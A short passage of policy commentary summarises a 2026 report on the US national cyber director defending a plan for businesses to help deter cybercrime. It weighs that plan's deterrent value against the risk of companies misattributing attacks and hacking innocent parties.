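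American officials have not given up on deterring small actors either. On September 30, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had defended a plan to let businesses help the government deter cybercrime. Many criminals want money and fear prison, so the plan could work on some of them. But each company involved could blame the wrong party and hack an innocent one, so the risk grows as more companies take part. Cairncross also urged organisations to focus on basic security, which avoids that risk.
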